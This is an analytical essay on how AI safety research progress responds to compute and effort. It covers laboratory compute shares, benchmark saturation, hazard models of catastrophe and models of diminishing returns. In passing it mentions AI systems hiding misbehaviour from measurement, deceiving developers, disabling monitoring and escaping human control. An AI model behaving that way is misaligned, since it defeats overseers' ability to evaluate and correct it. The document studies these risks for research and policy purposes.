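# Returns to AI safety research: how progress responds to compute and effort, and what that means for dividing resources between safety and capabilities

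## What a response curve is and what laboratories now spend on safety

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended, including when no one is monitoring it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an alignment team, an interpretability team that studies how large language models work internally, and a red team that examines the newest models' implications for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems.

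Safety research needs skilled people and compute, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* defines as the specialised chips, data centres and power that train AI models and run them for customers. To find out whether a training method removes deceptive behaviour, a researcher has to train models and then test them, and both steps use compute. Spending on compute rises further when AI agents run the experiments, because it then covers labour as well as equipment.

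A laboratory that doubles the compute it gives to safety research might get twice the safety, only slightly more than before, or several times as much. Which of these happens affects how much funders should spend, but nobody has measured the whole relationship between safety compute and the risk of catastrophe.

### Three uses for one pool of chips

The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts what a leading AI laboratory does with its compute into three uses. It serves customers, which means running finished models that answer questions, write code and do other paid work. It does capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods. And it does safety research. A chip that works on one of these for an hour does nothing for the other two in that hour, so extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability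 research. (Which of them should give way is a separate problem.)

Laboratories face this trade-off because chips are scarce. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. So there is no spare compute that safety researchers could use without taking it from other work.

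The listed uses overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and a better product, and a laboratory may learn about both safety and capabilities from the same experiment. Capability spillover, the usual name for the extent to which safety research also speeds up capability research, complicates every attempt to count what laboratories spend on safety.

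### The response curve

A response curve plots the resources put into safety research (compute, researchers or money) on the horizontal axis and the resulting safety on the vertical axis. Defining "safety" is hard, but the shapes the curve can take do not depend on the definition.

The simplest family is the power law, in which safety equals effort raised to some power, called the returns exponent. With an exponent of 1/2, safety is the square root of effort and returns diminish, so each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. With an exponent of 1, the curve is a straight line. With an exponent of 2, returns increase, so each unit adds more than the last. An S-shaped curve fits no single exponent, because its returns increase at first and diminish later. The S-shaped column below uses 17E²/(E² + 16), where E is effort, and the curve levels off at 17. All four curves give one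 unit of safety for one unit of effort.

| Units of effort | Square root (diminishing) | Linear | Squared (increasing) | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 | 13.6 |

Eight times the effort yields less than three times the safety on the square-root curve and sixty-four times on the squared curve. The S-shaped curve is hard to distinguish from the squared curve over the first doubling of effort, so someone with data only from that range might reasonably forecast increasing returns without end. However, the last doubling increases safety by only 60 percent.

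A spending decision depends on the marginal return, which is what one more unit of resources adds at the present level of spending. The average return, total safety divided by total effort, is easier to observe but can be badly misleading. On a power-law curve the marginal return is always the average multiplied by the returns exponent, so it is half the average on the square-root curve and twice the average on the squared one. On the S-shaped curve the ratio varies. The average return is 1.7 at both 2 and 8 units of effort, but the marginal return is about 2.7 at 2 units and about 0.7 at 8. A funder who knew only that past grants had produced 1.7 units of safety apiece could not tell which situation applied, although the next grant would do about four times as much good in the first as in the second. Even an impressive record of past successes in safety research is therefore not enough to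 decide whether to spend more.

There is also the matter of the curve moving. Spending more at a given state of technology moves a laboratory along its curve. A better AI model that helps with the research can lift the whole curve, so that the same spending buys more. Gan's model keeps the two effects apart by writing the growth of safety knowledge as a product:

growth of safety knowledge = σ(F) × y(s)

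Here s is the share of compute that goes to safety, F is how capable the models are, y(s) is the response curve, and σ(F) is safety productivity, which scales the curve up or down. Gan assumes that at a 5 percent share, half of what a laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated compute (it might come from studying models already in use) and the other half grows with the square root of the share. Doubling the share to 10 percent then raises learning by about a fifth. In one variant of the model, safety productivity triples as AI models advance, so a laboratory that kept its share at 5 percent would end up learning three times as fast. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but they show that moving along the curve can raise learning much less than a shift in the curve does.

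Shifts of some size seem to be happening. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 trial in which nine Claude agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap on one safety research problem. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour.

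The response curve is hard to estimate from historical data because safety spending and model quality have risen in the same years. A chart of safety results against spending could bend upwards even if returns diminished at every date, because better models raised the curve each year.

### What laboratories spend now

The most direct public figure comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three measurements for outsiders to follow, including how compute is allocated. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that safety received about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week, and about 12 percent of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out. The week ran from 13 to 20 July, according to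 Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

The estimate is useful but limited, because it covers only one week at a company whose large training runs start and stop. Gan notes that it rests on best-effort labels, and those labels depend on choices about what counts as safety. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as safety work. Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and therefore regards its figures as conservative. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips. A measure of compute barely captures such work, for example a team of twenty people reading transcripts and debating threat models.

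The gap between 6 and 12 percent is harder to interpret because the published numbers fit two explanations. Anthropic might direct its research agents to safety more often than it does its human staff. Equally, the lower figure might have a larger denominator because it includes big training runs, which are expensive and which people still direct.

Six percent of research compute is also a smaller share of all compute, and Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026 makes it possible to estimate that share. Gan calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 and 73 percent respectively, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives a further breakdown for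 the first half of 2026. Of $8.95 billion spent on compute and infrastructure, at most $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most an estimated $640 million to free access, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. If 6 percent of that $5.93 billion went to safety, it would be about $360 million, or about 4 percent of all compute spending. This estimate is rough because the sample week fell just after the half-year ended and internal use includes things other than research.

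The S-1 does not offer a way to do better either. In it, Anthropic says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides the split. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, also gave no figure for spending on safety research.

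The available estimates for OpenAI cover all research and development rather than safety alone. Gan collects several from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. (The corresponding estimate for Anthropic in 2025 is about 60 percent.) These shares include some safety work, so they give only an upper limit on OpenAI's safety share. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, of which one percentage point is $500 million.

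Publications offer a rougher comparison across companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to judge from titles which research outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concern safety. It warns against comparing DeepMind with the other two, since adding a paper to an index is different from putting a post on a company's front page. A larger problem here is that titles don't show how many resources the work used. An interpretability paper that took a week of chip time counts the same as a report on a model that took months to train.

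Better accounts are feasible, and several groups have worked out what they would involve. Chan and colleagues say companies could fairly easily track how they distribute their compute, and suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of all its workloads, recording the chip-hours each one used and details such as the user, model and type of work, and publish totals from it. They argue that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size would be tolerable for policing capability research, which takes 66 percent of compute in their illustrative example of a company under no restraint, but it could be as large as the whole safety share if that share is the size Anthropic reports.

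Measuring safety spending requires deciding which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, doubt that any classification could track exactly which activities improve capabilities. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. That is sensible if the aim is to slow AI progress by capping capability compute, because companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their work. But it is the wrong bias for estimating a response curve, because it undercounts safety compute. If a count leaves out a third of the real safety compute, each recorded unit looks one and a half times as productive as it was. If the omitted fraction changes as spending grows, the curve will have the wrong shape as well as the wrong height.

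### Shares that people have proposed

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get compute, but this does not establish how much of the pledged compute OpenAI delivered.

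OpenAI could have kept its pledge to the letter and still given safety a small and shrinking share of its chips, because the pledge covered only a fifth of the compute "secured to date" in mid-2023. On Epoch AI's figures, the company's data centre capacity then roughly tripled each year to 2025, so after two years a fifth of the original stock would be only about 2 percent of the new one. The comparison is loose, since compute "secured" may have included capacity on order.

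A safety budget set as a share of current spending, by contrast, grows with that spending. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier, so a constant percentage for safety would have meant nearly four times as much money.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Those budgets include salaries, and "ethical use" covers more than the work Anthropic labels as safety, so the size of the gap between a third and 6 percent is only approximate. More recently the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitoring and independent audits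 but, as Gan points out, sets no amount of compute for safety.

The size of the danger alone does not determine any of these percentages, because the case for spending more also depends on how much the extra research would achieve. Suppose a laboratory raised safety from 6 percent of its research compute to a third, with the total fixed. Safety compute would rise about five and a half times and capability compute would fall by more than a quarter. On a square-root curve, the laboratory would get 2.4 times the safety, and the last percentage point would add less than half of what the first had added. On a squared curve, it would get about thirty times the safety, and stopping at a third would be hard to justify. Calculating the best share requires some view of the curve, as well as further assumptions about what would be lost by slowing capability research. Anthropic, which has published more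 about its safety compute than most, told prospective investors in its draft prospectus that the returns on its safety investments are currently unclear.

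## Choosing the measure of safety: test scores, hazard or probability of catastrophe

Whether safety research has diminishing returns depends partly on how safety is measured. Suppose a laboratory has a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and each month of research halves the share that gets through, from 8 percent to 4, then 2, then 1. The share blocked rises from 92 percent to 96, 98 and 99, so returns diminish, with each month adding half as much as the one before. The same research shows increasing returns if the laboratory instead counts how many dangerous requests it takes, on average, for one to get through. That number rises from 12.5 to 25, 50 and 100, so each month adds twice as much as the one before.

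Anyone arguing about the shape of the response curve has to choose a measure of safety first. Ideally, one unit of the measure would be worth the same anywhere on the scale. Otherwise, the curve may bend only because the units differ in value. The four main candidates are counts of papers or solved tasks, benchmark scores, reductions in hazard, and reductions in the probability of catastrophe, ordered roughly from the easiest to observe to the closest to what a funder cares about.

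### Papers and solved tasks

Papers are easy to count but differ enormously in value. If researchers take the easy problems first, their output may slow just as the results matter more. If they learn to split their findings into smaller papers, output rises without improving safety. AI agents that can write papers at low cost make the count even less informative.

Solved tasks work better as a measure inside an experiment, where everyone attempts the same problem. The April 2026 trial of Claude agents, for example, compared the agents fairly with human researchers on one problem, but did not establish how much that problem matters for catastrophe. The agents also closed nearly all of the performance gap, so a better team could have scored only slightly higher.

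### Benchmark scores and their ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so a curve of scores against research effort has to flatten near the top, whatever the research achieves. For example, once a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, further research can add at most one percentage point.

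The last few points can matter more than all the earlier ones. Suppose an AI system will face 100 situations in which a single failure would be catastrophic, with the same independent chance of failing in each. A system that scores 60 percent will almost certainly fail somewhere, and one that scores 95 percent has only a 0.6 percent chance of getting through all 100. At 97.5 percent the chance is 8 percent, at 98.75 percent it is 28 percent, and at about 99.4 percent it is 53 percent. So the first 35 points achieve almost nothing, and the next four and a half make survival more likely than not. (Real failures are not independent, and few failures on a benchmark would be catastrophic, so only the pattern carries over.)

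Noise makes small gains near a perfect score hard to detect. Distinguishing a score of 60 percent from one of 80 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level takes about 40 questions. Distinguishing 97.5 percent from 98.75 percent takes about 900, although the failure rate halves in both cases.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how many benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the top models score close to the highest level yet reached and the differences between them are within the noise. They rated 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks as highly saturated, using an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores. Larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, although only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

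Those were mostly tests of general ability, but models also reach the maximum score on some safety tests. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried one well-known jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into dropping its safeguards) on 22 models, and 11 of them refused every request. When they averaged the results over three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation on a valid test may mean that models have mastered the task, in which case researchers should move on to a harder one. A perfect score alone doesn't show whether models have mastered the task or the test is too easy.

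### Scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also rise without any safety research, because models have become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates how often this happens. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of them that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used its value for each model as that model's capability score. They then compared the ranking of models by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark, using a correlation that is 100 percent for identical rankings and −100 percent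 for reversed ones. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they knew or could estimate. In the selected results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
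| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts at misuse | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the safety benchmarks ETHICS and TruthfulQA measured general ability about as well as tests designed to measure it.

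This makes historical data even harder to interpret, since a larger model can raise a laboratory's TruthfulQA score and make its safety spending look more productive than it was. Sycophancy scores can have the opposite effect, because good research might prevent sycophancy from getting worse, and a chart of scores against spending would then be flat.

Such scores may still have value despite the correlations. A model that makes fewer factual errors may be safer as a result, and the companies with the most compute may also do the most safety training, in which case some of the correlation comes from safety work. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research also seems to go well beyond their data. The two alignment benchmarks they examined measure whether people like a model's answers, which has little to do with whether the model would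 deceive its developers.

Their work on calibration is more useful for estimating returns. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, adds a calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score can still be used to compare two calibration methods on the same model, because this removes most of the difference in general ability. A laboratory that wants to know what its safety research added can likewise hold the model fixed and vary the research. But researchers tend to abandon such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular, as the same study found with image recognition tests.

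Later work has shown that a better-designed safety test can keep scores from rising with capability, though the scores may still be correlated with it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a model a factual question neutrally, then asked about the same fact while pressuring it to say something false, and counted a lie when the two answers conflicted. Across 27 models, training compute had an 87.3 percent correlation with accuracy and a −59.9 percent correlation with honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a similar difference among open models. Larger models tended to be more accurate but were not consistently more honest.

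It might even be correct for a model's capabilities to pull its safety score down. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety tests should measure the potential for harm. GPT-5, unlike GPT-2, could help someone design a weapon, so it may deserve the worse score. That is a reasonable way to judge a model, but it combines how dangerous the model is with how much protection the research has provided, and a response curve should measure only the protection.

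Safety benchmarks also often rank the same models differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to test. Benchmarks for the same capability tended to rank the models similarly. Benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Rankings on ethics and bias benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with each other. The overall findings held for models released both before and after October 2024. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a laboratory could raise one safety score and lower another by making its model more cautious.

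The choice of metric within a single benchmark can change whether safety scores appear to track general capability. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents' behaviour are safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on its headline metric, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with a broad knowledge test under a metric that gives equal weight to catching unsafe records and clearing safe ones, but only 0.16 under a metric that counts only the safe ones. So if a laboratory finds that scores on its preferred safety benchmark are unrelated to capability, the scoring rule may be the reason.

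*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and finds that few weight failures by severity. Without that weighting, preventing a hundred misfiled emails may earn the same credit as preventing a hundred attempts to disable monitoring.

### Hazard and safety knowledge

Hazard is a measure of danger itself. It is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes the catastrophe to be an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Hazards add up over time, so 0.01 a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12. To get through the year, the world has to get through every month, and multiplying twelve chances of 0.99 gives about 0.89. If the intervals become ever shorter, the product approaches e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard,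 and so

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A cumulative hazard of 0.12 gives an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. The two numbers are nearly equal when both are small, but the gap between them widens as the hazard grows. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

Gan measures safety knowledge, S, by how much it reduces hazard. Research lowers the hazard from H to H × e^(−S), so each increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in S halves it. This separates how dangerous the models would be without the research (H) from how much the research protects (S), which a test of potential harm combines. The measure also suits a regulator who wants to cap the hazard each month. In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard without any safety knowledge is about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times to meet the cap.

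Nobody can measure safety directly in this unit. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same equations, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to S and so multiplies later hazard by about 0.36. At that rate, hazard halves in about eight months. Gan chose the rate so that a twelve-month pause in capability research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Both percentages come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, but Gan chose to treat the second as the result of a pause. The baseline also assumes that knowledge gained on today's models protects equally well against stronger ones, which is far from certain.

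### From hazard to the probability of catastrophe

A funder who weighs safety against some cost needs the probability of catastrophe. One percentage point less risk prevents the same expected loss whether the risk was 90 percent or 10 percent, and the same is not true of one unit less hazard. (If the task is only to find the safest use of a fixed budget, the unit makes no difference, since the allocation with the lowest cumulative hazard also has the lowest probability of catastrophe.)

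Suppose that researchers gain their knowledge before the danger begins, so that it scales down the whole of the cumulative hazard. This simplifies Gan's model, in which knowledge builds up during the dangerous period and early hazard gets less protection. The result is

chance of survival = exp(−H e^(−S))

If h is the remaining hazard, H e^(−S), the chance of survival is e^(−h). More knowledge raises that chance at the rate h × e^(−h), which is the hazard still to be removed multiplied by the chance of surviving it. The rate is low when h is large, because even after research removes a lot of danger, what is left will probably be fatal. It is also low when h is small, because little danger is left to remove. The rate peaks when h equals 1, where its slope, (1 − h) × e^(−h), is zero. At that point the chance of survival is 1/e, or 37 percent, and the risk is 63 percent. The chance of survival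 is therefore an S-shaped function of knowledge, with increasing returns while the risk is above 63 percent and diminishing returns below it.

| Halvings of hazard | Remaining hazard | Risk of catastrophe | Hazard removed by the last halving | Risk removed by the last halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 93.75% | | |
| 1 | 1.39 | 75% | 1.39 | 18.75 points |
| 2 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 | 25 points |
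| 3 | 0.35 | 29% | 0.35 | 21 points |
| 4 | 0.17 | 16% | 0.17 | 13 points |

Every row adds the same amount of knowledge. Returns diminish from the start when measured by hazard, but when measured by risk they diminish only after the second halving of the hazard, which reduces risk by more than the first.

So people can agree completely about the research and still disagree about the shape of its returns, because they disagree about the level of risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent is already well past the point where the curve turns, and at that level hazard and probability are almost interchangeable. The 63 percent figure applies only to danger that safety research can reduce. If other causes add a cumulative hazard of 0.69 that research does not reduce, every gain in the last column is half as large, and the curve turns at a total risk of about 82 percent.

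### From effort to the probability of catastrophe

The S-shaped curve has knowledge on its horizontal axis, and a response curve has effort. If every halving of hazard costs the same, as it does in Gan's baseline for a laboratory that keeps its safety share constant, the two curves have the same shape. But later halvings may well cost more. To see how much this matters, suppose that hazard falls as a power of total effort, E:

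h = H × E^(−b)

Here E is 1 at the present level of effort, and H is the hazard at that level. If safety means the reciprocal of hazard, b is the returns exponent. With b = 1/2, halving the hazard takes four times the present effort, and halving it again takes sixteen times the present effort.

The marginal return to effort is now (b × h / E) × e^(−h). When effort grows by 1 percent, hazard falls by b percent, so h / E falls by 1 + b percent, while e^(−h) rises by b × h percent. The marginal return increases only if the rise outweighs the fall, which requires b × h to exceed 1 + b. Dividing by b gives the condition

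h > 1 + 1/b

The remaining hazard has to exceed 3 for b = 1/2, which means a risk above 95 percent. The risk has to exceed 86 percent for b = 1 and 78 percent for b = 2.

If the risk starts at 75 percent and b = 1/2, four times the present effort lowers it to 50 percent, and sixteen times lowers it to 29 percent. If the present effort is one unit, the first three extra units lower the risk by about 8 points each, and the next twelve by less than 2 points each. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured b and hazard may not follow a power law at all.

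Even so, under this condition a high risk is not enough to show increasing returns. At a 75 percent risk, returns increase only if b is above about 2.6, which means that doubling the effort cuts the hazard to less than a sixth of its previous level. At a risk of 63 percent or lower, returns do not increase for any value of b. Someone who believes the risk is in that range and still expects increasing returns needs a different mechanism, such as a threshold that research must cross before it protects anyone, or effort that steadily raises the log-odds of success.

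## Reasons to expect diminishing returns

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* notes that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, has written that it tends to think of the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of effort adds the same amount, so going from 100 researchers to 200 helps as much as going from 200 to 400. Such a curve eventually flattens more than any power law does. Whether it suits safety research depends on why returns would diminish, and some of the usual explanations fit safety research better than others.

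### Problems of unknown difficulty

Some research problems are all or nothing. For instance, half a method for detecting deception in an AI system may protect nobody. Owen Cotton-Barratt analysed such problems in a series of essays that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2014. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty and that researchers solve it only once they have put in that much effort. Progress is therefore a step function of effort, but nobody knows in advance where the step is, so the chance of success after effort z is the probability that the difficulty is z or less.

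A funder may not know even the order of magnitude of the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating all orders of magnitude as equally likely between a lower limit x and an upper limit y, which makes the difficulty "log-uniform". Then

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose a safety problem could take anything from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years to solve, and the chance of success is 25 percent after 10 researcher-years, 50 percent after 100 and 75 percent after 1,000. Each tenfold rise in effort adds 25 percentage points, but the first takes 9 more researcher-years and the last takes 9,000 more. The chance of success rises by about 1.1 points per researcher-year at 10 researcher-years and by about 0.01 points at 1,000.

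Even if a problem is solved only once total effort reaches a threshold, expected returns diminish if the threshold's position is uncertain enough. Expected returns increase where the probability density of the threshold is rising and diminish where it is falling. Two people might both have a median estimate of 1,000 researcher-years, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If one person's standard deviation is a factor of two, their expected returns increase up to about 620 researcher-years. If the other's is a factor of ten, their expected returns increase only up to about 5. Despite sharing a median estimate, they would disagree about whether returns are increasing or diminishing anywhere between about 5 and 620 researcher-years.

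Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some problems don't fit. If a problem combines a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part that is certain to take 1,000 units of effort, the first 999 units have no chance of solving it. A safety technique that needs years of well-understood engineering before anyone can try it would be an example.

In a later essay Cotton-Barratt works out what the model implies for someone choosing between problems. If researchers have already put in effort z without success, one more unit of effort solves the problem with a probability of about k/z, where

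k = p / ln(y/z)

and p is the chance of solving it by the time total effort reaches y. Because of the logarithm, large errors about difficulty have small effects. Consider two funders who are both sure of eventual success, one by 100 times the effort so far and the other by 10,000 times. They disagree about the upper limit by a factor of 100, but their estimates of the marginal return differ only by a factor of two. The effort already spent matters far more, since ten times as much of it cuts the marginal return roughly tenfold.

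This is a good argument for working on neglected problems only if researchers might solve them soon. Cotton-Barratt adds a correction factor for problems that are currently out of reach, such as sending people to other stars. If the central problems of alignment are also out of reach, that factor could be close to zero, and we should not expect a high return today just because few people have worked on them.

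### Fields with many problems

Funders usually support a field rather than a single problem. Cotton-Barratt argues that a field's actual returns, not just its expected returns, will be roughly logarithmic if it contains many problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude and whose benefits are unrelated to their difficulty. For example, if ten problems take about 1 researcher-year each, ten take about 10 and ten take about 100, each group brings about the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the group before it.

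This result holds even if researchers don't know which problems are easy, because they still finish the easy ones first if they divide their effort equally among all the problems. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, researchers work in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. As effort rises from 1,000 units to 2,000, the marginal return falls by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 on a logarithmic curve. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

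The exact curve depends on how many poor opportunities there are for every good one. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* considers a funder who funds the best opportunities first. Suppose the total amount the funder can spend at a cost-effectiveness of q or better is proportional to q^(−α), with α above 1. The total good done then grows as spending to the power 1 − 1/α. If α is 2, this is the square-root curve, and as α approaches 1 the curve approaches a logarithm. Open Philanthropy's 2021 model of the returns to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, implies an exponent of 0.625. Cotton-Barratt suggested in a comment that a logarithm might describe how hard it is to find breakthroughs, while a power law might describe the returns to funding research, because a funder who advertises will receive many mediocre proposals. That seems plausible, and it means a funder and a laboratory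 could face different curves in the same field.

As evidence of diminishing returns, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's observation that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew linearly while resources grew exponentially. US approvals of new drugs show a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt notes that a shortage of easy discoveries may not fully explain it. Both are historical trends, so other changes over the same decades could have raised or lowered them.

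More seriously, this reasoning may not apply to a field as young as AI safety. Cotton-Barratt says that his theory breaks down at the start of a field, where returns may be higher than logarithmic. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors is a weak proxy for progress, but if the finding holds for safety, doubling the size of the field would yield about 41 percent more of them, so returns would still diminish, but more slowly than in a mature field.

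Some people go further and say that a field without a settled method has no easy problems to pick first. This would hold only if no problems were easy until someone invented the concepts that made them so. Not knowing which problems are easy isn't enough, because researchers who spread their effort evenly still solve the easy ones first. Parts of alignment theory may well lack those concepts, but that is harder to believe of work such as testing filters or measuring sycophancy, where researchers already have methods and scores.

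### Searching for the best idea

The models above add up the benefits of many solutions. But a laboratory that wants to train a model safely may use only one training method, so only the best idea its researchers find matters. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models research as a search for the best technique. Researchers draw new production techniques from a probability distribution, and a draw helps only if it beats the best technique found so far.

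After N draws, the chance that the next one sets a new record is 1/(N + 1), whatever the distribution. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N, which grows like the logarithm of N. This helps explain the puzzle Kortum set out to solve, which is that research employment in the United States rose sixfold in four decades while patenting stayed roughly constant. If a patent corresponds to a record, an industry has to keep multiplying its draws to produce patents at the same rate.

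The value of record-setting ideas depends on the tail of the distribution, which determines how common exceptional ideas are. If the tail is thin, as in an exponential distribution, the expected value of the best of N ideas grows like ln N. If it is a thicker Pareto tail, where the chance that an idea exceeds a value v is v^(−k), the expected best grows like N^(1/k) for k above 1.

| Ideas tried | Expected best, exponential distribution | Expected best, Pareto distribution with k = 2 |
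|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 177 |

Going from 1,000 ideas to 10,000 improves the best one by less than a third if their quality follows the exponential distribution, and more than triples it if their quality follows the Pareto distribution. Returns diminish in both cases, as they do for every distribution with a finite average and some spread, because each new idea is less likely than the last to be the best so far. The tail of the distribution affects only how quickly returns diminish.

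There is little evidence about the tail for safety ideas. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes research ideas as having a long tail, with most of them mediocre and a few highly influential. That impression is widespread, but it is consistent with both k = 1.5 and k = 4, which imply returns exponents of 0.67 and 0.25.

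The search model also assumes that researchers recognise the best idea when they find it. Two of the interviewees thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI systems can already generate plenty of both. Errors of judgment don't always change the shape of the curve. If ideas and errors both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, picking the idea that looks best yields about 71 percent of the gain from perfect judgment, however many ideas there are. But if the errors have a thick tail and the ideas a thin one, the idea that looks best in a very large search will usually be an ordinary one that someone badly overrated, so searching further makes the result worse. This is a particular concern for safety, where a method that merely hides bad behaviour can score as well as one that removes it.

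However, researchers can change the distribution they draw from. A report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an older example from capability research. Raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programming tasks an AI model passed from about 65 percent to about 75 percent, and on that trend even a trillion dollars would raise it to only 90 percent. By the time CSET published the report, users had already beaten those scores by applying existing models more inventively. Steeply diminishing returns to search within one approach may therefore be weak evidence about the returns to looking for a new one.

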